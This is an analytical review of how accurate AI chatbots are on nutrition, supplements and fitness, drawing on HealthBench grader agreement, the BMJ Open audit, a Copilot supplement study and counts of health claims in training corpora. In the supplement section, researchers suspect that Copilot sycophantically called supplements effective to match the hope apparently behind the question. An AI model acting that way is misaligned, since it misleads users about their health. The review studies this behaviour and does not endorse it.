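A researcher who knows the share *k* of the key's answers that are right can work back from a model's score to its true accuracy, *a* = (score + *k* − 1) / (2*k* − 1). With a score of 0.74 and a key that is right 80 per cent of the time, *a* is 0.9. The researcher can estimate *k* by having two specialists write keys separately. If each is right with probability *k* and their errors are independent, the keys will agree on a share *k*² + (1 − *k*)² of the questions. Two keys that are 98 per cent right should match on 96 per cent of questions, and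 two that are 80 per cent right should match on 68 per cent.

All of this assumes independent errors, but a model and a key can share the same mistakes. If *c* is the share of questions on which both are wrong, the score is *a* + *k* − 1 + 2*c*. With the weaker key, if all of the model's errors fall on questions that the key also gets wrong, *c* is 0.10 instead of 0.02 and the score rises from 74 to 90. That happens to equal the model's true accuracy, but the audit misses all ten of the model's errors and marks ten correct replies wrong. A worse model that reproduced all of the key's mistakes would score 100 while being right only 80 per cent of the time.

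*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues in which an AI system's agreement with a reference standard can range from 40 to 100 per cent when experts reproduce that standard only 70 per cent of the time. The formula above gives the same range for a model and an answer key that are each right on 70 per cent of questions, depending on how much their errors overlap.

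Independent errors in the answer key therefore inflate the count of wrong answers in an unsettled field, while errors the model shares hide some of them. Specialists probably believe few of the misconceptions that circulate on social media. They are more likely to believe outdated professional advice, such as the old rule on peanuts, which would also appear many times in a model's training corpus. Shared errors are even more likely if the test author used a chatbot to draft the key.

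### How often graders agree

The best evidence on how consistently experts grade chatbots comes from HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, and graders decide whether each reply meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. When two or more physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5 per cent of the time. If every criterion had a definite answer and physicians disagreed only because of independent mistakes, that rate would imply that each physician was right about 87 per cent of the time.

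Chance could account for much of the 77.5 per cent agreement. Physicians decided that the reply met the criterion 77 per cent of the time, and two people who answered "met" at random at that rate would agree in about 65 per cent of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55 to 75 per cent from HealthBench's creators, both for agreement between physicians and for agreement between physicians and the automated grader, GPT-4.1. That range is probably lower because HealthBench's measure gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as the common one.

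In HealthBench, physician graders disagreed about as often on questions where medicine has no firm answer as on questions with no uncertainty. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.4 per cent of cases where the only uncertainty was medical ambiguity and on 13.2 per cent of cases where nothing was uncertain. The rate rose to 28.0 per cent where the user had left out information or phrased the question unclearly.

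Of HealthBench's seven groups of conversations, the one about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement between physicians, at 19.2 per cent. This suggests that grading can be reliable even when the medical question is unsettled. A likely reason is that physicians who can't agree on the answer can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. There are two reasons for caution in applying this to supplements and fitness. The analysis used 34 criteria that physicians had already endorsed by consensus, so it left out many points on which they might have differed. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two physicians can make the same mistake.

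The finding about missing information may matter more for audits of nutrition advice. The question "Is creatine safe?" leaves out the person's age, dose and kidney function. If one grader pictures a healthy 25-year-old and another pictures a patient with kidney disease, they could mark the same reply differently even though they agree on every fact about creatine. A test author can fix this by adding a sentence about who is asking.

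Much of the disagreement has no known cause. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over borderline ones. Their specialty made little difference, and differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Some of the rest may be inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and reached the same diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

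Newer health tests use more detailed criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, as 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, each with its own criteria written by physicians. The added detail may help less than hoped, because in the original HealthBench the choice of criterion explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with similar criteria, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 grading decisions and found "substantial but non-uniform" agreement. Difficult cases often involved replies that were broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

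Agreement figures from different tests are hard to compare because researchers choose what counts as agreeing. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five clinical experts ranked models' replies about managing health at home. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.645 to 0.808 between pairs of raters. But the researchers counted two raters as agreeing if their ranks for a reply were no more than one place apart, so two experts would count as agreeing even if one ranked a reply first and the other ranked it second.

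### The National Academy of Medicine panel

The National Academy of Medicine's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI* describes a Google-funded project to have a panel of specialists grade chatbot answers about nutrition. Google first worked with Tufts University's Food is Medicine Institute to assemble common nutrition questions and answers, then asked the Academy to convene an independent panel. Nine experts were to evaluate answers to 100 questions without knowing whether a Gemini-based model had written each answer alone or with information from human experts. At least two panellists would independently rate each answer for accuracy, safety, completeness and overall quality.

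The panel's definition of accuracy combines two of the three standards. An answer must match the best available evidence and be consistent with medical consensus, and it must also represent the population broadly. This works well when evidence and consensus agree. The Academy's description gives no rule for when they conflict, so one panellist could mark down an answer on protein for going beyond the trials while another marked up the same answer for matching what most dietitians say.

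Such splits are quite possible because the panel includes Bradley Johnston, lead author of the disputed red meat guideline, and Qi Sun of Harvard's school of public health, where some of the guideline's leading critics work. This mix is a strength if the panel publishes the spread of its ratings. If it reports only averages, a mediocre answer and an answer that divided the panel could get the same score.

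The Academy received $140,000 from Google to support its staff and a publication. Panel members are unpaid and rate the answers independently, but Google staff join meetings to review and clarify the ratings. Two of the nine members disclosed ties to food industry groups, including the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the Almond Board of California. Google also plans to use the panel's feedback to refine its models, so the panel's idea of a correct answer would influence both the models' training and their scores.

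The funding covered May 2025 to May 2026, and the Academy promised a paper on the panel's methods and lessons. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, when the project's page still described it as forthcoming. For now, the panel is useful as an example of design but offers no evidence on how accurate Google's answers are.

### Scoring against a spread of opinions

A test can keep all of the experts' answers instead of reducing them to one. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this because it distinguishes a model that gave a wrong answer from one that gave an answer only a minority of physicians support. They cite two measures that Kopanichuk and colleagues proposed, RPAD and RRAD, which compare an AI system's output with several experts' opinions instead of one reference answer. Both measures judge the output relative to how closely the experts agree with one another.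 Kopanichuk and colleagues found that experts often differed more from each other than from the AI.

Such methods need enough experts to show how opinion is spread. In HealthBench, 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was one against one, which could reflect either a lone dissenter or an even split in the profession. Lampová and Musiienko had ten experts score each of 40 chatbot consultations on nutrition, enough to distinguish a nine-to-one split from a five-to-five split.

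A scoring formula can reward false certainty even when it uses the whole spread of expert opinion. Suppose seven of ten experts say that a man who eats red meat daily should cut down, and three say he needn't. If a reply earns credit equal to the share of experts who agree with it, a model that always says "cut down" averages 0.7 points. A model that mirrors the experts, saying "cut down" 70 per cent of the time and "no need" 30 per cent of the time, averages only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The formula therefore favours a flat statement of the majority view, even though the question is contested. To reward a reply that reports the division, the test has to include a question about how experts divide and score the model's estimate against the actual split.

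A 70 per cent majority among experts doesn't make a claim 70 per cent likely to be true, because they may all be relying on the same weak study. It is best to treat the split as a fact about expert opinion and to grade separately what a reply says about the evidence.

### Testing whether a model hedges enough

Another approach checks whether a model expresses doubt where it should, without judging whether its answer is correct. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on automated auditing, includes a suite of hedging tests. An AI model acting as auditor proposes a subject on which another model might be overconfident, writes questions about it and runs a program that counts hedging words in the replies. A reply with none counts as "unhedged", and the auditor tests whether the share of unhedged replies exceeds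 33 per cent.

The audited model was GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. With the statistical method that Madras and colleagues propose, the auditor reported about 12 patterns of unhedged replies per run, and nearly all of them held up in a second test with 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own behaviour produced seven or eight claims per run, and on average fewer than one held up in the second test.

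The 33 per cent threshold comes from the auditor's instructions, which assume that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67 per cent of the time. Madras and colleagues give no source for the figure, and it's hard to see where one could come from. If a question really is contested, a good reply should make that clear every time, so a model that states one side as fact in 30 per cent of its replies should not pass. If the auditor has mistaken a settled question for a contested one, a good model might never hedge. The figure would make sense if about two-thirds of the questions were contested and the rest were settled, but then the correct rate would change with that proportion.

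Calibration cannot supply the number either, because it measures how well stated confidence matches how often a model is right, which depends on which replies carry doubt as well as how many. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user judge any particular answer. They also note that a model can be well calibrated on a whole test but badly calibrated on one topic within it.

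The auditor's instructions include a doubtful example, "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?", because experts mostly agree that they don't. A fairly good reply, "No. Trials have not found that effect", would probably count as overconfident because it contains no hedging word. "Seed oils cause inflammation, which may lead to heart disease" would count as hedged because it contains "may", although that word qualifies the wrong claim.

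Other researchers have tried to measure hedging less crudely. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts four groups of words separately: modal words such as "might", expressions of personal doubt such as "I believe", contrasts such as "however", and limits on scope such as "usually". Limits on scope often make a statement more exact without making it less confident. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a language model to look for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. This can catch doubt expressed without any of the listed words, but the result is still only "hedged" or "not hedged", so it can't show whether the hedging was appropriate.

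Madras and colleagues designed the task to find out whether their method avoids false discoveries, and almost any fixed threshold would do for that. To test good judgement, the task also needs a matching set of settled questions. The suite's stated aim covers both kinds, but the published auditor instructions deal only with contested topics, so a model could pass by hedging everything. With both sets, an auditor could subtract the rate of hedging on settled questions from the rate on contested ones. A model that hedged in 67 per cent of replies regardless of topic would meet the suite's assumption but have a difference of zero. A model that hedged in 95 per cent of replies on contested questions and 5 per cent on settled ones would have a difference of 90 percentage points.

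## How accurate chatbots are on nutrition, supplements and fitness

Most of the evidence that chatbots do worse on nutrition and fitness than on other health subjects comes from the audit already mentioned, which Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten in each of five fields. They used the free versions, according to Eickhoff in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). Half the questions were closed, which meant they called for a definite reply and often had one correct answer in line with scientific consensus. The rest were open and usually called for a list, as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" would.

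According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts from each field graded the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the reader followed it without professional guidance. They rated 124 of the 250 answers (49.6 per cent) problematic, 49 of them highly so.

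| Field | Problematic answers | Standardised score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 22% | −2.57 |
| Cancer | 26% | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | 56–64% (inferred) | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | 64–72% (inferred) | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | 72% | +4.35 |

The percentages for vaccines and cancer come from epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026). Tiller gave the nutrition percentage in a New York Times article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026). These figures leave 64 problematic answers out of the 100 on stem cells and athletic performance combined. The two ranges depend on the assumption that the percentages follow the same order as CIDRAP's standardised scores. Across nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance, two-thirds of the answers were problematic, compared with about a quarter for vaccines and cancer.

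BMJ Group's widely repeated figure from the audit, that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, is wrong. Eickhoff gives the same 58 per cent as the share of Grok's answers with any problem. If Grok had produced 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, the other four chatbots would have averaged five each, and the audit would almost certainly have found a significant difference in quality among the five. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) gives a z-score of +2.07 for Grok's excess, which works out at 15 highly problematic answers against an expected ten or so. According to epocrates, Tiller and colleagues note that Grok learned partly from posts on X, but about five extra highly problematic answers are weak evidence that this affected its accuracy.

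### Possible causes of the gap

Weak expert agreement can't fully explain chatbots' errors on nutrition, because chatbots also did badly on closed questions, which were the most likely to have an agreed answer. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, reports that 75 of the 125 answers to closed questions were acceptable and 9 were highly problematic. The other 41 were somewhat problematic, which brings the problematic share to 40 per cent. Some of those 41 may have given the right "yes" or "no" followed by a misleading explanation, because the experts also marked answers down for incompleteness and false balance. Chatbots did worse on open questions, where 74 of 125 answers were problematic, 40 of them highly so.

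The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) quotes two of the audit's questions, "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" Experts have clear answers to both. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria and has no established advantage over pasteurised milk, but it has many enthusiasts online. A chatbot that recommended a daily glass would have failed on a question that is settled but publicly disputed, and the failure would presumably have counted towards nutrition's 72 per cent.

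The definition of a problematic answer probably widened the gap. Researchers have shown few supplements to be effective for anything, so nearly any list of "the best supplements" will include some that may not work. A chatbot could have a high error rate on nutrition without making a false claim if it answers the question as asked and leaves out how weak the evidence is. This is false certainty, in the terms of the previous section. It depends on thin consensus but can occur without skew in the training corpus.

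A different pair of experts graded each field, so the gap between nutrition and vaccines could also have come from a stricter pair in nutrition. Differences in strictness explained little of the variation among HealthBench's 186 physicians, but they could matter more here because each field's result depends on only two people.

Ten questions is a small sample of a field, and each question accounts for five answers, or ten percentage points of the field's score. If all five chatbots had passed or failed every question together, nutrition would have had problematic answers on about seven questions out of ten and vaccines on two. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Nutrition's 36 problematic answers are not a multiple of five, so the chatbots didn't agree completely. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger than in that case, but still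 much weaker than 50 independent answers per field would provide.

Eickhoff thinks the audit's leading questions probably inflated the error rates, but adds that most people don't word their health questions carefully either. Jeukendrup similarly defends the design because confusion, fear and headlines influence what people really ask. This debate mainly concerns the overall figure of 50 per cent, not the gap between fields.

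The auditors also chose all five fields because misinformation is common in them. If popular misinformation were enough to cause errors, vaccines should have been among the worst fields, but they weren't. Eickhoff points out that vaccines and cancer have large, well-structured bodies of research, which would put a lot of accurate text into a training corpus. Developers may also have worked harder on these subjects in post-training, since a chatbot that discourages vaccination is more likely to cause a scandal than one that oversells magnesium. The audit can't separate these two explanations.

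The audit offers some evidence about false certainty, but accounts of how often the chatbots qualified their answers seem to conflict. BMJ Group says the answers came with few caveats or disclaimers. By Ticong's figures, however, 179 of the 250 answers included a caveat or a recommendation to see a professional, ranging from 28 of 50 for ChatGPT to 44 of 50 for Gemini. Both could be true if most of the disclaimers were general. A reader can't learn from "Talk to your doctor" which of the five supplements listed above it has any evidence behind it. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit ignorance or challenge a question. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and on alternatives to chemotherapy. Tiller also found the opposite fault in a Grok answer about Covid-19 vaccines that contained "elements of false balance".

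### Supplements

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) avoided unequal questions in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* by asking the same one every time. They asked Microsoft's Copilot, in Japanese, whether each of 30 of the best-selling supplements in Japan was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. Copilot searched the web and wrote its answers with GPT-4. It then had three modes (creative, balanced and precise), so the 180 questions produced 540 answers. The researchers collected the answers between July and September 2023, so the results are for a product that is now several generations old.

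Two physicians wrote the answer key by classing each pairing of a supplement with a condition as effective, uncertain or ineffective, based on summaries of studies by Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition. They rated only three pairings effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot called the supplement effective in 220 of its 540 answers. At most nine of those could have been right, because it was asked about each of the three effective pairings once in each of three modes.

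Overall, 179 answers (33.1 per cent) matched the physicians' verdict. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would produce 180 matches on average. The physicians judged 177 of the 180 pairings either uncertain or ineffective, so a program that always gave the more common of those two verdicts would have been right on at least 89 pairings, or 49 per cent.

Some of Copilot's errors are debatable. Competent physicians could draw the line between "uncertain" and "ineffective" in different places, and up to 150 of the 361 mismatches may be confusions between those two ratings. Other parts of the answer key are also open to challenge. Many specialists, for example, would call the evidence on turmeric for joint pain thin. But in at least 211 answers, Copilot called a supplement effective when the physicians had not. A better answer key would probably still count most of those answers as errors,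 because they could only be right if dozens of popular supplements worked against major diseases.

Copilot's performance varied a lot between conditions. In the table, "blogs" means blogs, personal articles and other unregulated medical websites. Liu and colleagues report the share of citations to these sites separately for only three conditions, but a combined share for the other three can be calculated from their totals.

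| Condition | Answers of "effective" (of 90) | Correct answers (of 90) | Share of citations to blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 15 | 44 | 55% |
| Joint pain | 29 | 43 | 59% (combined) |
| Diabetes | 31 | 31 | 59% (combined) |
| Obesity | 42 | 23 | 69% |
| High blood pressure | 55 | 22 | 59% (combined) |
| Constipation | 48 | 17 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the model's good result on cancer to the text available to it. Authorities scrutinise claims about cancer treatment, and experts increasingly agree that no credible evidence supports treating cancer with supplements. An earlier Japanese study also found no advertisements that promoted supplements as effective cancer treatments. The model cited blogs more often and gave fewer correct answers on obesity and constipation, which fits this explanation.

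Joint pain and high blood pressure fit the pattern less well. Companies market joint supplements heavily, and Liu and colleagues use glucosamine for joint health as their example of a scientific controversy, in which even meta-analyses disagree. Yet Copilot was almost as accurate on joint pain as on cancer. It cited blogs significantly less often on high blood pressure than on obesity, but it was no more accurate. It also called supplements effective more often for high blood pressure than for any other condition.

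Much of the variation comes from how often Copilot answered "effective". Excluding those answers, it was right in 44 of 75 answers on cancer and in between 19 and 22 of 35 on high blood pressure, about the same rate. Copilot may have been so positive about supplements for blood pressure because Japan has long let companies market approved foods to people with slightly raised blood pressure, though the researchers did not examine this. Japan allows similar claims about body fat and bowel regularity, but not about cancer. Such advertising could have affected the answers even where Copilot cited few blogs.

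The question was worded the same way for every condition, so the wording can't explain the differences between conditions, but it may explain why Copilot was so positive overall. Someone who asks "Is royal jelly effective against diabetes?" may seem to hope for a yes, and Liu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency of models to go along with what a user appears to want. Copilot often stated its positive answers flatly, but when it answered no, it tended to add that the supplement might still have some benefit or act indirectly. Many answers later weakened their own opening claim, for example by saying that effects vary from person to person.

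Copilot's sources were poor. Of 3,081 links, 61.4 per cent led to blogs and similar sites. Liu and colleagues class 27.3 per cent as verified, but the largest group of these, 241 links, led to food and drug manufacturers. Only 413 links, or 13 per cent of the total, led to hospitals, government bodies, research sites, professional associations or conferences. In 54 answers, at least one cited page didn't support the claim it was cited for. The links show what Copilot found when it searched, so they are only indirect evidence of what GPT-4 had learned from its training corpus.

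Liu and colleagues contrast these results with two earlier tests, in which the same product was 81 per cent accurate on diets for kidney patients and about 64 per cent accurate on the protein content of foods. They take this as evidence that models do well where guidelines are clear and badly where the science is unsettled. The contrast gives that view some support, but choosing one of three verdicts for each of 180 pairings is a very different test from one on diet plans.

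### Sports nutrition and training plans

Only 50 answers in the BMJ Open audit concerned athletic performance. Solomon and Laye (2025), in *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)*, tested sports nutrition in more depth. They used basic and advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 2024. In their first experiment, they asked how to eat for training and for racing, and rated the replies against published guidelines. Accuracy ranged from 31 per cent for Claude Pro to 74 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Longer, more detailed prompts helped Claude but made little difference to the other two.

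Their second experiment was a multiple-choice test based on a sports nutrition certification exam. Scores ranged from 61 per cent for Claude Pro, again the lowest, to 89 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Pro scored twice as high on the exam as in free conversation about the same field. As in the audit, the format of a question seems to affect accuracy a great deal.

Exam questions also need agreed answers, which keeps out most unsettled questions, such as whether endurance athletes need only drink when they are thirsty. Solomon and Laye cite two articles from 2016 that take opposite sides on this. A chatbot could do well on the exam and still handle that question badly. The experiments covered only sports nutrition, so they can't show whether it is unusually hard for chatbots.

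Studies of chatbots' exercise advice have mostly evaluated whole training plans. Solomon and Laye cite a 2024 study by Düking and colleagues in which coaching experts did not rate ChatGPT's plans for runners as optimal, though the plans improved when the prompt contained more information. This tests how well a plan suits a particular runner, so it provides little evidence on whether chatbots repeat popular but unsupported claims about topics such as stretching or recovery, as the argument about training text predicts.

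Diet plans have similar problems. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Using ChatGPT for Sports Nutrition Advice* warns that athletes who rely on such advice may eat too few calories and too little carbohydrate. In its example, a dietitian would have recommended 2,500 to 3,000 calories a day. The Oman Observer describes a Turkish study in which five chatbots planned meals for fictional 15-year-olds with excess weight. The menus averaged about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's. Specialists would largely agree that a growing teenager shouldn't eat so little, so weak expert agreement doesn't explain this error well. Skewed training text may explain it, because popular writing about weight loss often favours severe restriction.

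### Tests of newer models

Companies have worked on their chatbots' health answers since the audit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta said in April 2026 that more than 1,000 physicians had helped select training data for its updated model, and OpenAI has been working with more than 250 physicians, partly to help its models recognise uncertainty. Tiller told the New York Times that chatbots probably give more appropriate answers now, but he doubted that all their problems had gone.

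*Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling* (Hruška, Jílková and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct check. It is the source of the 40 expert-scored nutrition consultations mentioned in the previous section, which were rated by ten experts. The study gave 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Llama four invented patients, one each with obesity, osteoporosis, inflammatory bowel disease and endometriosis. Most of the chatbots improved over the year, ChatGPT and DeepSeek the most. They were still weakest at tailoring advice to the patient, and they tended to assume a Western diet.

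*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. In May 2026, the researchers asked five chatbots the same 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan nutrition: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4), Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Five raters trained in clinical nutrition compared the answers with points the researchers had drawn from guidelines and reviews, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They judged 47 of the 290 answers (16 per cent) potentially unsafe. DeepSeek had the fewest of these, with 6 out of 58, and Doubao the most, with 14.

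The 16 per cent that Zhou and colleagues found is far below the 72 per cent that Tiller's team reported for nutrition. Better models are one possible reason. Another is that Zhou and colleagues used neutral questions that people commonly ask, whereas Tiller's team wrote theirs to provoke errors. The two teams also counted different things. Tiller's team would have rated an answer that recommended a harmless but useless supplement as problematic, while Zhou and colleagues might well have rated it as safe.

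All 47 unsafe answers came from 14 of the 58 questions, and about two-thirds of the answers to those 14 were unsafe. Several chatbots from different companies must therefore have failed on the same questions. This may be because they learned from similar text, or because the questions were demanding.

The topics of those questions don't fit well with the idea that chatbots make errors where expert agreement is weak. They included plant sources of vitamin B12, iodine from seaweed, selenium from Brazil nuts, infant feeding, and numbness or tingling after a change to a vegan diet. On B12, experts agree that vegans need a supplement or fortified foods, because the usual plant sources are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues say that many of the unsafe answers combined correct general information with a dangerous ambiguity, such as a supplement dose without any clinical context. However, they had excluded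 questions that were matters of opinion or that general guidance could not answer. Their study therefore shows that current chatbots still make mistakes on fairly settled questions, but not whether they make more on unsettled ones.

Tests in other medical fields allow a rough comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers patients' questions about respiratory problems. Its raters found 88.0 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, 81.3 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0 per cent of Grok 4.1's. In the vegetarian study, 87.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 79.3 per cent of Gemini's were safe. These similar figures suggest that nutrition is no longer far harder for chatbots than mainstream medicine, but the studies used different standards ("clinically acceptable" and "safe") and different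 versions of ChatGPT.

Accuracy ratings, by contrast, were slightly lower in the vegetarian study, where ChatGPT's median was 4.00. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (2026), on human papillomavirus infection, reports an average of 4.37 out of 5 for ChatGPT-5.5 Instant. Different raters and scales could easily account for the difference.

The type of task can matter more than the field. Eickhoff describes a test of 21 models on medical diagnosis, a well-studied subject. Given only a patient's age, sex and symptoms, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80 per cent of the time. Once they had examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90 per cent. A comparison between nutrition and another field would be misleading if the questions in one of them left out more of the information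 needed to answer.

Less formal checks also suggest that glaring errors have become rarer. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a man who read in ChatGPT's reply that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Their answers were good but left out important details. In *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?*, the dietitian Ludlam-Raine (2025) reviewed ChatGPT's and Google's replies to five nutrition questions for the British Dietetic Association. Ludlam-Raine found that the replies explained the basics clearly and often got broad principles right.

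Chatbots still do poorly on stem cells, another weak field in the audit. Researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which some clinics offer to treat with stem cells. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Sellers write much of what a patient will find online about stem cells, as they do with supplements.

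Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between fields with current models. Nutrition advice has improved, but answers about vaccines and cancer probably have too, so the gap could now be narrower, about the same or wider in relative terms. Putting Tiller's 50 questions to today's chatbots would be a simple way to find out. Neither the audit nor the Copilot study broke down its published results by how settled each question is, but Liu and colleagues have the data to do this for the 2023 answers, by comparing Copilot's accuracy on pairings that the physicians classed as uncertain with its accuracy on those they classed as ineffective.

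## What the training text says about disputed health claims

The argument's second premise is that training text departs furthest from the evidence on unsettled questions. Most companies keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT or Gemini, but some research groups publish theirs. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) searched three open corpora for twelve disputed medical claims and estimated how many documents endorse each one.

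### Counting documents for and against

The three corpora are Dolma, with 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), RedPajama, with 1.2 trillion, and C4, with 0.15 trillion. For each claim, Jia and colleagues chose two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and used a search tool to find documents that contained both. Many of these mention the two words in unrelated places, so the researchers kept up to 100 documents in which the words appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classed each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The support ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that took either side. The researchers also used the sample to estimate how many supporting documents the whole corpus contains.

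| Claim | Support ratio in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimated) | Support ratio in C4 | Support ratio in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a strict diet regimen) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
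| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats Covid-19 | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Masks lower oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G causes Covid-19 | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS (a type of bleach) treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

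Most of the text that takes a side agrees with the experts. In Dolma, supporting documents outnumber opposing ones on only three of the twelve claims. Even so, nearly a third of the documents that take a side on vaccines and autism support a link.

A claim can dominate the text about it even when few documents support it. Dolma contains about 330 documents in favour of magnet therapy for arthritis and about the same number in favour of the idea that vaccines contain microchips. Supporting documents make up 66 per cent of those for or against magnet therapy and 4 per cent of those for or against the microchip claim, which implies about 170 documents against the first and nearly 8,000 against the second. Journalists and fact-checkers had good reason to deny the microchip claim, but hardly anyone writes an article to say that magnets don't help arthritis. Text may therefore become lopsided wherever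 people have little reason to publish a correction. That often happens when experts have little to report, but it can also happen when a false claim is obscure.

The ratios are rough. If half of a sample of 100 documents took a side, the margin of error on a ratio of 61 per cent would be about 14 points either way. Some of the C4 figures mean very little, such as the 58 per cent for MMS, which rests on an estimated eight supporting documents. Many documents took no side, and these were largely junk, such as long lists of terms, often in several near-identical copies. Some documents also oppose true claims. Of the documents in Dolma that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17 per cent were against, mostly because of personal stories.

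The documents supporting the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few were research papers or medical encyclopedia entries. This matches the account of where bad text comes from, at least for claims that experts reject.

### Whether answers follow the ratios

Jia and colleagues also tested four models on the twelve claims: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct, all small and old by current standards. When the question was whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85 per cent of answers denied it and 10 per cent supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", only 54 per cent denied it and 31 per cent supported it. The models' training text was the same in both cases, so the wording of the question alone tripled the rate of support.

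The models did worst on the claims with the most lopsided text. Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo all failed to deny that fluoride causes cancer or that magnets help arthritis. Across all twelve claims, however, the balance of the text was only weakly related to the models' answers. The researchers scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support, then added the scores for the two wordings. The correlation between this total and the support ratio was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is below the roughly 0.59 needed for statistical significance with twelve claims. The correlation with the raw number of supporting documents was −0.20, which slightly supports the idea that the balance of the text matters more than the quantity.

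The same study found a much stronger link for a simpler kind of knowledge, the meanings of abbreviations that doctors use. Models expanded an abbreviation more accurately when more documents showed its meaning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Hospital notes often contain "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", but only about 12 documents in Dolma explain it, and none of the open models could expand it. Nobody disputes what an abbreviation means in a given note, so a model only has to see that meaning often enough in training.

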